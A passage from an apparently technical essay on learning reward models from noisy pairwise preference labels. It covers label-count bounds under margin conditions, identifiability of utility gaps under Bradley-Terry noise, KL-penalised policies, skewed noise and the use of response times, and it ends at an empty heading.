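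The proof of Theorem 4 has two other problems. It bounds the probability that the sum of the two utilities is small, but a near tie requires their difference to be small. The bound also does not go to zero as the band around zero narrows. Assuming that the difference between the utilities has a bounded density avoids both problems. The theorem can also be repaired by assuming that the feature differences are well-behaved, though an extra logarithmic factor then lowers α slightly below 1/2.

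The learning algorithm behind Theorem 4 comes from *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020). It repeatedly searches for proof that its current weights w are wrong. If each label y is coded as +1 or −1 and each pair is given a non-negative importance T, then for the true weights w* the average of T·y·(w*·Δ) equals the average of T·(1 − 2p)·|w*·Δ|, which is never negative. So if the algorithm finds importances that make the average of T·y·(w·Δ) negative, w cannot be right, and the algorithm updates it. It searches using pairs in a band on one side of the hyperplane defined by w, restricted to a region where w and w* are likely to disagree.

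The algorithm needs on the order of (d/ε)^(O(1/α)) labels, where d is the number of features and O(1/α) is a constant multiple of 1/α. With α = 1/2 this is a polynomial, as Theorem 4 requires. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a dependence on 1/ε^(1/α) is unavoidable in general. A developer who mostly compares very similar responses could need far more labels, because α is smaller when more pairs have small gaps. For example, if the share of pairs with gaps below s grows like √s instead of s, α falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

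Hsu and Mazumdar give much sharper counts for a more specific case, in which the feature differences are standard normal and the labels are logistic. Let β be the standard deviation of the utility gaps when the noise has unit scale. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, estimating the direction of the weight vector to within a distance ε takes about d/(β²ε²) labels if β is below 1, d/(βε²) if β is between 1 and 1/ε, and d/ε if β is above 1/ε. The ranking depends only on this direction. Because the feature differences are standard normal, the ranking error is the angle between the true and learned directions divided by π, so a ranking error of 1% corresponds to ε ≈ 0.031.

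| Standard deviation of gaps, β | Rough label count for 1% ranking error, 10 features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 300 |

The omitted constants make the individual figures unreliable, but the rows can still be compared. Learning the ranking takes roughly thirty times as many comparisons when the gaps are about as wide as the noise as when the labels are almost clean. Halving the ranking error then requires four times as many comparisons, rather than the twice as many needed with almost clean labels.

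If the data contains no near ties, noise only multiplies the number of comparisons needed by a constant. Massart and Nédélec show that when 1 − 2p is at least h on every pair, the excess label error is at most about V/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor. Dividing by h gives a limit on ranking error of about V/(nh²), compared with V/n for clean labels. If every gap is at least 1, then h = 0.462 and that constant is about 4.7. If the smallest gap is 0.1, it is about 400.

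### What do misranked near ties cost?

All these counts are for ranking error, but misranking a near tie usually costs little utility.

Suppose utility gaps are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the noise is unit logistic, and a learned function misranks only the pairs whose gap is below 0.2 in absolute value. Its ranking error is 20%, but it agrees with 61.0% of the labels, compared with 62.0% for a perfect ranking. Choosing the option it ranks higher loses the size of the gap on each misranked pair, an average of 0.02 per pair over the whole dataset. Choosing by coin flip would lose 0.25 per pair, so the function keeps 92% of the benefit that a perfect ranking has over coin flips.

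The table compares this with other functions that also misrank a fifth of the pairs.

| Misranked pairs | Ranking error | Label accuracy | Utility lost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.0% | 0 |
| All gaps below 0.2 | 20% | 61.0% | 0.02 |
| A random fifth | 20% | 57.2% | 0.10 |
| All gaps above 0.8 | 20% | 53.6% | 0.18 |

Functions with the same ranking error differ by a factor of nine in lost utility. Ordering them by label accuracy gives the correct order of lost utility, and the drop in accuracy is nearly proportional to the utility lost.

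This follows from the weights in the two averages. Excess label error gives a misranked pair the weight tanh(g/2), where g is the size of its gap, and lost utility gives it the weight g. The ratio g/tanh(g/2) is close to 2 for small gaps and rises slowly as they widen. If no gap exceeds G, then

2 × excess label error ≤ lost utility ≤ (G/tanh(G/2)) × excess label error.

For G = 1, the upper factor is 2.16, so label error determines lost utility to within about 8%. The factor rises to 2.6 for G = 2 and 5.1 for G = 5, so label error determines lost utility less precisely as the gaps widen.

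Ranking error gives no comparable guarantee. With uniform gaps, a ranking error of r is compatible with any loss from r²/2 to r − r²/2. In other datasets the loss can be arbitrarily close to zero. The construction for Theorem 2, for example, has only one pair, with a tiny gap, so a learner that misranks everything still loses at most that gap. Together, the inequality above and the √(V/n) bound give a finite bound on lost utility that holds for every distribution of pairs, as long as the gaps have an upper limit. The impossibility result therefore applies to recovering the order, not to choosing well between the two options in a pair.

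Lost utility can also fall faster than ranking error as labels accumulate. In the normal model of Hsu and Mazumdar, a learned direction at an angle θ from the true one has a ranking error of θ/π and loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of a perfect ranking's benefit over coin flips. A ranking error of 10% therefore loses 4.9% of that benefit, and an error of 5% loses only 1.2%. With noisy labels, halving the ranking error takes about four times as many comparisons, but also cuts the lost utility to about a quarter.

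When most label error is unavoidable, a developer who accepts a small relative increase in it can lose a lot of utility. Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that coming within a constant factor of the lowest possible label error is not enough to identify the true function. In the uniform example, the lowest possible label error is 38.0%. A function with a label error one tenth higher, 41.8%, could misrank up to 39% of the pairs. It would also lose about 0.08 units of utility per pair, almost a third of the benefit over coin flips.

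The reassuring figures also depend on the noise having the same scale on every pair. Suppose raters compare two programs, one of which has a security flaw that is hard to spot. The true gap might be 3, but if the noise on this pair is 30 times larger than usual, the labels look like those for a gap of 0.1. Misranking the pair then adds only 0.05 to its expected label error but loses 3 units of utility. A mistake loses little utility only if the options really are about equally good, and as Marschak pointed out, choices alone may not reveal why people waver.

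### Guarantees for deep reward models

Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, extend this kind of analysis from linear utilities to neural networks. They again measure lost utility, in this case regret, which is the average true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward model scores highest from a fixed set for each prompt, instead of the truly best one.

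Luo and colleagues use a version of Tsybakov's margin condition. It limits the share of prompts on which the best response beats some alternative with a probability within t of one half to at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)), the same exponent as in Tsybakov's condition. They prove that if the learned rewards have mean squared error E, regret is at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)), compared with E^(1/3) without the margin condition. Ignoring constants, a mean squared error of 0.001 limits regret to 0.1 without the condition, 0.032 with α = 1/2, and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1.

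These exponents are valid but can be improved. The learned rewards can rank a response that is worse by g above the best response only if their error in comparing the two is at least g. Regret is therefore no larger than the average error, which is at most of order E^(1/2). This bound improves on E^(1/3) and requires no margin condition. At α = 1/2, the natural value for Bradley-Terry labels, the bound with the margin condition is also of order E^(1/2), so the condition does not improve the exponent.

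The margin condition does help if we bound small and large losses separately, as Audibert and Tsybakov do for classification. Losses of at most t contribute at most t times the share of prompts with margins of at most t, and this product is of order t^(1/(1−α)). A loss g above t is at most g²/t, so these losses contribute at most about E/t. Choosing t to balance the two terms gives a regret of order E^(1/(2−α)). For α = 1/2 and a mean squared error of 0.001, this is 0.01 instead of 0.032.

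Luo and colleagues combine their regret bound with a bound on how quickly a network trained by maximum likelihood learns the rewards. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of its inputs and that the data includes enough comparisons between the different responses. With d input dimensions, smoothness b (roughly the number of derivatives that the reward function has) and N comparisons, the main term of the regret bound falls like

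N^(−b/((d+2b)(3−2α))),

apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 10, b = 2 and α = 1/2, the exponent is −1/14, so halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as much data. The sharper exponent for regret reduces this to about 1,450 times. Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions, for which either rate would be hopeless. If reward models learn from practical amounts of data, it must be because human preferences have much more structure than smoothness alone.

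Luo and colleagues also test the effect of ambiguous labels in a simulation with ten input dimensions, two responses per prompt and 16,384 training comparisons. They replace the win probabilities of between 10% and 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of ambiguous comparisons rises, regret on clean test data increases and varies more between runs.

They interpret this as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. However, the simulation makes labels ambiguous without regard to the true rewards, so many of the affected pairs still have wide reward gaps. On about half of the affected pairs, the worse response becomes slightly more likely to win. In a random utility model with equal noise, labels are ambiguous only where the reward gap is small, so choosing the worse response loses little reward. The experiment therefore shows the harm from losing information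 about pairs that matter, which is closer to the hidden security flaw than to a true near tie.

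## Can noisy labels reveal how much better one option is?

Labels without noise reveal only the order of the options. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the true utilities could be 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, or 2.0, 1.99 and 0, and more labels on these pairs would not distinguish the two cases. When labels are noisy, the win rates depend on the size of the utility gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model with unit noise, if A beats B in 73.1% of comparisons, the gap between them is ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.0, and if B beats C in 52.5%, the gap is 0.1. A learner that knows the link function F can therefore recover the gaps by applying the inverse of F to the win rates.

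Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for agents that act over many steps. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on all possible stretches of behaviour, a learner can work out the reward of every step that can occur. Noise-free labels never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero would produce the same labels.

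Noise-free labels don't show how much better one outcome is than another, and this matters when outcomes depend on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky action with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better by 0.5 on average. If the win were worth 9, the risky action would be worse by 0.5. Noise-free raters who compare outcomes give the same labels in both cases, because they always prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss.

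With unit logistic noise, raters mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Telling the two cases apart with 95% confidence takes about 63,000 labels. If the noise is ten times as large, raters prefer the win 75.0% and 71.1% of the time, respectively, and about 1,400 labels are enough. More noise makes the size of the gap easier to learn here, because raters who almost never make mistakes provide almost no information about it.

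Under Bradley-Terry with unit noise, the table compares learning which option is better with 95% confidence, using the same bound as before, with estimating the gap to a standard error of a tenth of its size. For a gap g and n labels, the standard error is about 1/√(n·F(g)·(1 − F(g))).

| Utility gap | Win rate of the better option | Labels to learn the order | Labels to learn the size |
|---|---|---|---|
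| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 28 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 9 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 6 | 22,000 |

A wider gap between two options always makes their order easier to learn, but the size of the gap is easiest to learn when the better option wins about 92% of the time.

### The logistic loss fits win rates

The logistic loss fits the probability of a label rather than the label itself. Training passes the difference between two scores through F and compares the resulting probability with the labels. This is the main reply to the common worry that reward models learn to reproduce noisy labels instead of the true utilities.

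Suppose A beats B in a share q of comparisons and the reward model puts A ahead by d. The expected loss per label is

−q·ln F(d) − (1 − q)·ln(1 − F(d)).

The slope of the expected loss in d is F(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when F(d) = q, meaning d equals the true gap. For q = 0.731, the expected loss is 0.582 at d = 1, 0.693 at d = 0 and 1.351 at d = 5. A reward model that predicts A will almost always be preferred therefore has a higher loss than one that scores A and B equally. Label error doesn't reveal this overconfidence, because it is 26.9% for every positive d.

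The fitted model thus includes the noise, and predicting the label probabilities as well as possible means recovering the true utility gaps. This reply assumes that F is correct and that the function class contains the true utilities. When the class doesn't contain them, minimizing the logistic loss can even produce the wrong order, as in the earlier example with accuracy and detail.

Learning how much better one option is also takes enough data, and reward models are rarely trained on the same pair twice. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025; the conference version of their 2024 paper) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot arena that ranked 130 language models. Each language model in the arena took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, so its win rates are well measured. In reward modelling, a response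 typically appears in one comparison. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the predicted gap between winner and loser grows, so one label alone cannot determine the size of the gap. A reward model can learn a sensible gap only by treating similar pairs alike, so that their labels together act like a win rate. A large network that memorises its training labels loses this benefit.

### How accurate are the fitted gaps?

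Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, answer this for linear utilities and Bradley-Terry labels. Each response has d known features φ and a true utility θ·φ. The learner uses maximum likelihood, which means it picks the weights θ̂ that make the n observed labels most probable. This is the same as minimising the logistic loss. If Δ is the difference between the features of two responses in a training pair, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

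√(average of ((θ̂ − θ)·Δ)²) ≤ C·√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n)),

apart from a small regularisation term. C is a constant, and the average runs over the training pairs. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted utility gaps, so halving the bound on that error takes four times as many labels.

The factor γ is the lowest slope that F has at any possible gap. Where F is nearly flat, a large change in the gap hardly changes the win rate, so labels say little about the gap. The Bradley-Terry slope is 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Raising the largest possible gap from 2 to 5 therefore multiplies the number of labels in the guarantee by about 250. (The bound for pairs, Lemma 3.1, takes the slope at LB, where L and B limit the lengths of φ and θ. Two utilities can differ by 2LB, and Theorem 4.2 in the same paper uses that figure.)

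Sun and colleagues find the same weakness in their bound for neural networks. They show that the error in a fitted gap grows roughly in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. This factor is 4 at a win rate of 50% and 101 at 99%. They conclude that developers should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. This advice suits a developer who wants a small absolute error in the gaps, but near ties are still the hardest pairs to order correctly.

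In Theorem 7, Ge and colleagues extend the maximum likelihood bound to other kinds of noise. They require a positive number γ such that

F′(z)² − F″(z)·F(z) ≥ γ for all z.

The condition ensures that the loss curves upwards, so weights far from the best ones have a clearly higher loss. But no link function satisfies it for all z. For the logistic F, the left-hand side equals F³(1 − F), which goes to zero as the gap widens in either direction. For any other F, the condition would make the slope of ln F fall by at least γ for each unit increase in z. The slope would eventually become negative, which is impossible because F never decreases.

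The theorem holds if the condition applies only to gaps that can occur. In the setting of Ge and colleagues, no gap is wider than 1, and F³(1 − F) is at least 0.014 on that range. Gaussian noise also meets the condition on any bounded range.

A learner can estimate the gaps on the training pairs accurately and still get the weights wrong. If the two responses in every pair differ by the same amount in accuracy as in detail, the labels can't show which feature matters more. Ge and colleagues therefore also assume that the pairs vary in every direction of the feature space, which extends the bound to the weights. Without enough variation, a reward model can be badly wrong about responses that the training pairs hardly cover. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a four-option example in which choosing the option with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels the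 learner has.

Raters sometimes rank several responses at once, and developers often split each ranking into pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that fitting these pairs still recovers the weights if the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. In that model, the rater picks the best response by Luce's formula, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each pair in such a ranking follows Bradley-Terry, although the pairs are not independent. Fitting the whole ranking at once gives a more precise estimate when there are many labels.

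### Choosing which pairs to compare

Theorem 8 of Ge and colleagues shows how little noise-free labels can reveal about the weights. Suppose that in every training pair, x′ scores higher than x on every feature. The weights are nonnegative, so x′ always wins and the labels teach the learner nothing. With two features, the weights could be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and no guess lies within a distance of 0.7 of both. (The theorem covers every error tolerance below 1, which is too broad. It measures error by squared distance, and with two features the guess (0.5, 0.5) is never off by more than 0.5.)

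Bradley-Terry labels on the same pairs can reveal the weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for detail, and x′ is ahead by 0.6 in accuracy and 0.2 in detail. The utility gap is 0.48, so x′ wins 61.8% of comparisons. A learner that knows F can recover the gap from this rate and solve 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.48 for the accuracy weight w, which gives w = 0.7. Ge and colleagues point out that, contrary to the usual intuition, noise with a known structure adds information to each comparison.

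A learner that can choose its own pairs doesn't need the noise. To find out whether the weight w on accuracy exceeds some value c, it compares two options that differ by 1 − c in accuracy and by −c in detail. The utility gap is w − c, so the label shows whether w is above or below c. Starting from c = 0.5 and halving the range each time, six noise-free labels locate the weight to within 0.01. Theorem 9 extends this binary search to m features, where getting within a distance ε of the true weights takes on the order of m·log(√m/ε) labels, or roughly 70 for ten features and ε = 0.01. The search assumes that the learner can construct options with whatever features it needs. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for text.

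Theorem 10 adapts the search to noisy labels by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. As the search closes in on the true weights, the gap w − c shrinks and the labels become nearly random. The win rate at the narrowest gap that the search must resolve is p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)), and the theorem puts the total number of labels at the order of

log(1/δ)/(p₀ − 1/2)².

For Bradley-Terry, F(z) − 1/2 is about z/4 for small z, so 1/(p₀ − 1/2)² is about 16(m − 1)/ε². This covers only the repetitions of one question. The proof also multiplies by the number of questions, a factor of order m·log(√m/ε) that the theorem leaves out. The full count grows like m²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

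Ge and colleagues conclude that learning from chosen pairs takes far fewer labels than learning from randomly drawn pairs. Their comparison looks too favourable to choosing pairs, because it relies on a count of order √m/ε from the proof of Corollary 11. It also uses a distance of ε as the target when the learner chooses pairs and a squared distance of ε when it doesn't. If both learners must get within a distance ε, the bound for randomly drawn pairs is of order m/ε², provided the features vary enough. This is about a factor of m lower than the bound for chosen pairs. Corollary 11 itself states only that the number of labels is polynomial, which is correct.

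For ten features, a distance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the search uses about 14 million labels with the constants in the proof of Theorem 10. Maximum likelihood needs about 45,000 by the standard large-sample approximation, if the pairs are random and the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The 14 million is a worst-case guarantee and the 45,000 is an approximation, but loose constants are unlikely to explain a difference this large. The search uses most of its labels on near ties, then keeps only the majority answer and discards the win rate.

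Choosing pairs can still help a learner that uses maximum likelihood. If it compares options that differ by the full range on every feature, with the direction of each difference chosen at random, it needs only about 8,000 labels. Choosing pairs also lets it avoid uninformative datasets.

### The additive constant and the noise scale

Win rates depend only on the utility gaps relative to the noise, so even unlimited comparisons of whole responses can't determine the additive constant or the scale of the utilities. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao fix the constant by convention, requiring the weights to add up to zero. When a language model receives one reward per response, the constant doesn't affect which response is best.

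Adding a constant to the reward can matter a great deal when an agent collects a reward at every step and can decide when to stop. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 for each step towards a goal, and so takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between equally long stretches of behaviour, but the agent now gains 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues' result avoids this problem because it includes comparisons between stretches of different lengths.

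The noise scale is also unknown. Developers usually set it to 1, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao do. If the true scale is 2, every fitted gap between options is half the true gap.

This changes a policy trained with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. As Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, set out, the best policy under such a penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

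(probability under the starting policy) × exp(η × reward),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The table applies this to A, B and C, with η = 1 and a starting policy that picks each response a third of the time.

| | Noise scale 1 | Noise scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| B beats C | 52.5% | 51.2% |
| Fitted gap, A over B | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fitted gap, B over C | 0.1 | 0.05 |
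| Policy's probability of A | 58.8% | 45.8% |
| Policy's probability of B | 21.6% | 27.8% |
| Policy's probability of C | 19.6% | 26.4% |
| Gain in true utility over the starting policy | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The people being modelled have the same true utilities in both columns, and both reward models rank the responses correctly. But the policy trained on the noisier labels gains only half as much.

The developer can correct this by doubling η, and in practice they don't need to know the noise scale to do so. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that the ambiguity disappears if the developer fixes how far the policy may move from its starting point and adjusts η to match. In the example, the first column's policy has a KL divergence of 0.136 from the starting policy, and the second column's has 0.033. Raising η until the second policy also reaches 0.136 gives exactly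 the probabilities in the first column.

One value of η cannot correct for noise that varies between prompts. If raters are twice as noisy on essays as on code, the same true gap looks half as large on essays, and the policy improves less on essays than it should.

### When is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to be order-consistent, meaning it ranks every pair correctly, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true utility works as well as the true utility itself.

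They use this to justify a simpler reward model, a classifier that looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. If the opponents for a prompt all come from the same distribution, a response with a higher true utility wins more often, so the classifier can recover the order within that prompt. For example, if the opponents of A, B and C are drawn at random from these same three responses, A wins 66.0% of its comparisons, B wins 43.1% and C wins 40.8%. On the logistic scale, the gaps are 0.94 between A and B and 0.095 between B and C, close to the true values of 1.0 and 0.1. But the scores need not be comparable between prompts, because a mediocre response wins often against weak opponents.

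The argument is right for picking the best of several responses to a prompt. Aouad and colleagues used reward models trained on their noise-free and Bradley-Terry labels to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. With both kinds of label, the highest gold reward they reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. For their smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with noise-free labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. The gains were not necessarily equally large, however, and in their theory the guaranteed gain depends on the noise scale.

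To train a policy well with a KL penalty, a developer needs to know the ratios between utility gaps as well as the order of the responses, though not the absolute size of the gaps. Suppose there are two equally common prompts with two responses each, and the better response is ahead by 1.0 in utility on one prompt and by 0.1 on the other. The starting policy chooses at random. With the true utilities as rewards and η = 1, the trained policy picks the better response 73.1% of the time on the first prompt and 52.5% on the second, for an average utility gain of 0.117. An order-consistent reward model might instead put the better response ahead by the same amount on both prompts. At the same average KL divergence, the policy then picks the better response 66.6% of the time on each prompt and gains only 0.091, or 78% as much, because half of the divergence now comes from the prompt where the choice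 makes little difference.

Decisions under risk also need these ratios. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of data identify rewards well enough to compute an optimal policy, but noise-free comparisons do not, because order alone is not enough when actions have random outcomes. They also caution that their positive result for Bradley-Terry labels relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise".

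A small error in F can reverse such a decision. Suppose a risky action has an 80% chance of winning 1.4 and a 20% chance of losing 5, so its average value is 0.12, compared with 0 for a safe action. Raters compare each outcome with the safe one, and their noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.2 per option, which earlier gave nearly the same curve as unit logistic noise. A learner that assumes Bradley-Terry estimates the win at 1.36 and the loss at 6.43, so it ranks the risky action 0.20 below the safe one. The estimate of the loss is so far off because it depends on very rare mistakes: raters prefer the loss to the safe outcome in 0.16% of comparisons, whereas logistic noise would have produced 0.67%.

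Knox and colleagues avoid this dependence on noise by changing what the labels measure. In their model, raters judge how far each stretch of behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions, and ignore how lucky the outcome was. A rater who thinks the gamble is worth taking prefers the risky action even when it loses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels of this kind identify the optimal policies with or without noise. The proof assumes raters can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they have little expertise in the task.

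A learner can also find the ratios without knowing F in advance. Suppose A beats B exactly as often as B beats C. The two gaps must then be equal, so the rate at which A beats C is the win rate for a gap twice as wide. With enough such triples, a learner can work out the whole link function, apart from its scale. Theorem 3 of Kallus makes this precise for data that contains triples with gaps of almost every size.

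*Sign-SZPO* (2025) described the possible loss from wrongly assuming Bradley-Terry as non-negligible, and a later simulation by Kallus suggests that the choice of link function F matters in practice. Kallus trained policies on 1,000 comparisons with ten possible actions per prompt, and gradually replaced the logistic F with a curve that is nearly flat around zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy itself with the logistic loss, did well with the logistic F but got worse as the curve changed. The best of the methods that estimate F from the data did at least as well as DPO throughout. All of these methods still assume that the same F applies to every pair.

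## What if the noise is skewed, or the raters want different things?

The methods above all assume the noise has the same distribution for every option. If so, most labels on a pair favour the better option, whatever the distribution looks like. If not, most labels can favour the worse option, and collecting more of them then increases a learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

### When is the majority right?

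Suppose x′ is better than x by a utility gap g, and let D be the noise on x minus the noise on x′. Then x′ wins if D is below g, and x wins if D is above g. As before, D is symmetric around zero if the two noise terms are independent draws from one distribution, so Pr(D > g) = Pr(D < −g). Leaving out exact ties, the better option's lead is

Pr(x′ wins) − Pr(x wins) = Pr(D < g) − Pr(D < −g) = Pr(−g < D < g).

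This is the probability that the noise difference is smaller than the gap g. (For unit logistic noise it equals tanh(g/2), the weight of a misranked pair in the excess label error.) It is always positive, because if we cut the number line into intervals shorter than g, the noise falls into at least one of them with positive probability, and two independent draws then have a positive probability of both landing in that interval. The majority is therefore right for any noise distribution that the options share, even a heavily skewed one.

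By the earlier argument, the better option still wins at least half the labels when the noise differs between options, as long as it is symmetric for each. But the better option may win fewer than half if only one option's noise is skewed.

Suppose a rater compares two new responses, perceiving A as worth 0 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, and B as always worth 1. A is worth 1.2 on average, so it is better, but B wins 60% of the labels. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels puts B ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The correct ranking disagrees with 60% of the labels and the wrong one with 40%, so a learner that minimises label error will rank the pair wrongly.

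This treats the mean as the true utility. If the noise is identically distributed across options, using the median instead would shift every utility by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Here the choice determines the ranking, because A's median is 0 and B's is 1.

By McFadden's argument, the same numbers can also describe two groups of raters who make no mistakes. Suppose 60% of raters value A at 0, 40% value it at 3, and everyone values B at 1. If each rater labels the pair once, the labels look just like the noisy rater's. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the two cases, because a noisy rater who draws fresh noise each time gives different answers 48% of the time, while members of the two groups never change their answer.

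### What response times can add

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that, without assumptions about the noise, choices alone cannot reveal which option is better, so no analysis of the noisy rater's labels alone could discover that A is better. A win rate shows how often the perceived difference is positive, but not how large the difference is. A rater who picks one option 90% of the time may perceive it as better by 1 on those occasions and as worse by 19 on the rest, which makes the other option better by 1 on average.

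Their example of natural skew is a person who chooses between $1 for certain and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of $20. The person values an amount m at m^α, where α reflects their attitude to risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The lottery is worth 20^(α−1) and the sure dollar is worth 1. The person picks the lottery only when α exceeds 1, which is 40% of the time, even though the lottery's average utility is 1.05, higher than the dollar's.

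That average depends on how we scale the utilities. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number never changes their choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a scale on which $1 is worth 1 for every α. If we instead set the value of $20 to 1 for every α, the lottery is worth 0.05 and the sure dollar 0.096 on average, so the sure dollar is better.

To get further without assumptions about the noise, they use the fact that people tend to answer faster when the options differ more. In their model, the response time in each comparison is a decreasing function of the size of the difference that the person perceives on that occasion. The analyst doesn't need to know the function. Let p be the share of comparisons that x wins against y, and let H_x(t) and H_y(t) be the shares of choices for x and for y that people make within time t. Then x has the higher mean utility, or at least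 an equal one, if

H_y(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · H_x(t) for all t.

Once we multiply both sides by 1 − p, the condition is that, at every moment, the answers given so far include at least as many for x as for y.

The proof is short. The answers given within time t are those where the perceived difference d, counted as positive when it favours x, exceeds some size v in either direction. The condition therefore implies that Pr(d > v) is at least Pr(d < −v) for every v. The mean of d is

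∫ [Pr(d > v) − Pr(d < −v)] dv, with v running from 0 to infinity,

so it cannot be negative.

In the example with A and B, the rater perceives a difference of 2 when choosing A and of 1 when choosing B, so the choices for A come sooner. Out of 100 answers, the first 40 are all for A and the remaining 60 are all for B. Neither option leads throughout, so the condition favours neither. This avoids the majority's mistake of ranking B above A, but it doesn't show that A is better. The condition can never favour an option that loses most of its comparisons, because a favoured option must have at least half of the answers once all are counted. To learn that A is better by 0.2, the learner would need more information, such as how response time depends on the perceived difference.

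An analyst who uses the condition loses little if the noise is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any model with symmetric noise, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller, satisfies the condition for the better option.

Under symmetric noise, response times can even show which of two options is better when nobody has compared them, if each has been compared with a third option, z. Suppose z beats x with probability p. The fastest (1 − p)/p of the choices for z are those where the perceived difference exceeds twice the true gap, because under symmetry such differences are as common as negative ones. The response time at that percentile therefore depends only on the gap. In the first section's example, with utilities of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the best response beats the middle one 73.1% of the time and the worst 75.0% of the time. The percentiles to compare are therefore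 the 37th for the middle response and the 33rd for the worst. The response time is slightly longer for the middle response, so the middle response is closer to the best one and must be better than the worst.

### Response times in reward learning

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, relates response time to utility. A person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches b, and they choose the first option, or −b, and they choose the second. The total drifts at an average rate v, which is the difference in utility between the two options for that person, so wider gaps lead to quicker answers. If we ignore the response times, the person chooses the first option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

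Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply this model to anonymous raters who have different utilities and may each contribute only one label. They count each label as plus or minus one and weight it by a function of its response time, chosen so that the weighted labels average to the mean utility gap for any mixture of raters. A very quick answer after time t gets a weight of about b/t, and very slow answers get almost no weight. The raters must share one value of b, but the developer can estimate it from the distribution of the fastest response times.

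In their simulations, the error of a Bradley-Terry fit levels off as data accumulates, while their estimator's error keeps falling. They also tested the estimator on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The target was the average of preference weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, both estimates were close to the target. Theirs had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with it, an error of 3.6 degrees, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry, an error of about 6.5 degrees.

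The assumption of a shared b matters because if one group of raters is more cautious than another, it takes longer to answer, and the estimator tends to understate how strongly that group feels. Differences in reading speed would have a similar effect.

Evidence from text is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to predict wider reward gaps for comparisons that the same rater answered faster. With simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the raters' additional tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the link between time and strength of preference. When they replaced the times with the level of agreement among four raters, the reward model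 scored 3.0 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2. This agreement is a rough win rate, so the result supports collecting repeated labels more than timing them.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also use response times, but to help a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, infer a new rater's utilities from a few labelled examples. They prove that a simplified transformer stays biased for some raters even with unlimited labels, and report that response times remove this bias. The proof covers only a single layer with linear attention, which applies a fixed linear map to an average of the labelled examples, so it does not support their conclusion that binary labels make such adaptation impossible even for expressive transformers. With varied pairs and unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, ordinary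 logistic regression would recover the same rater's weights.

### Hidden context and the Borda score

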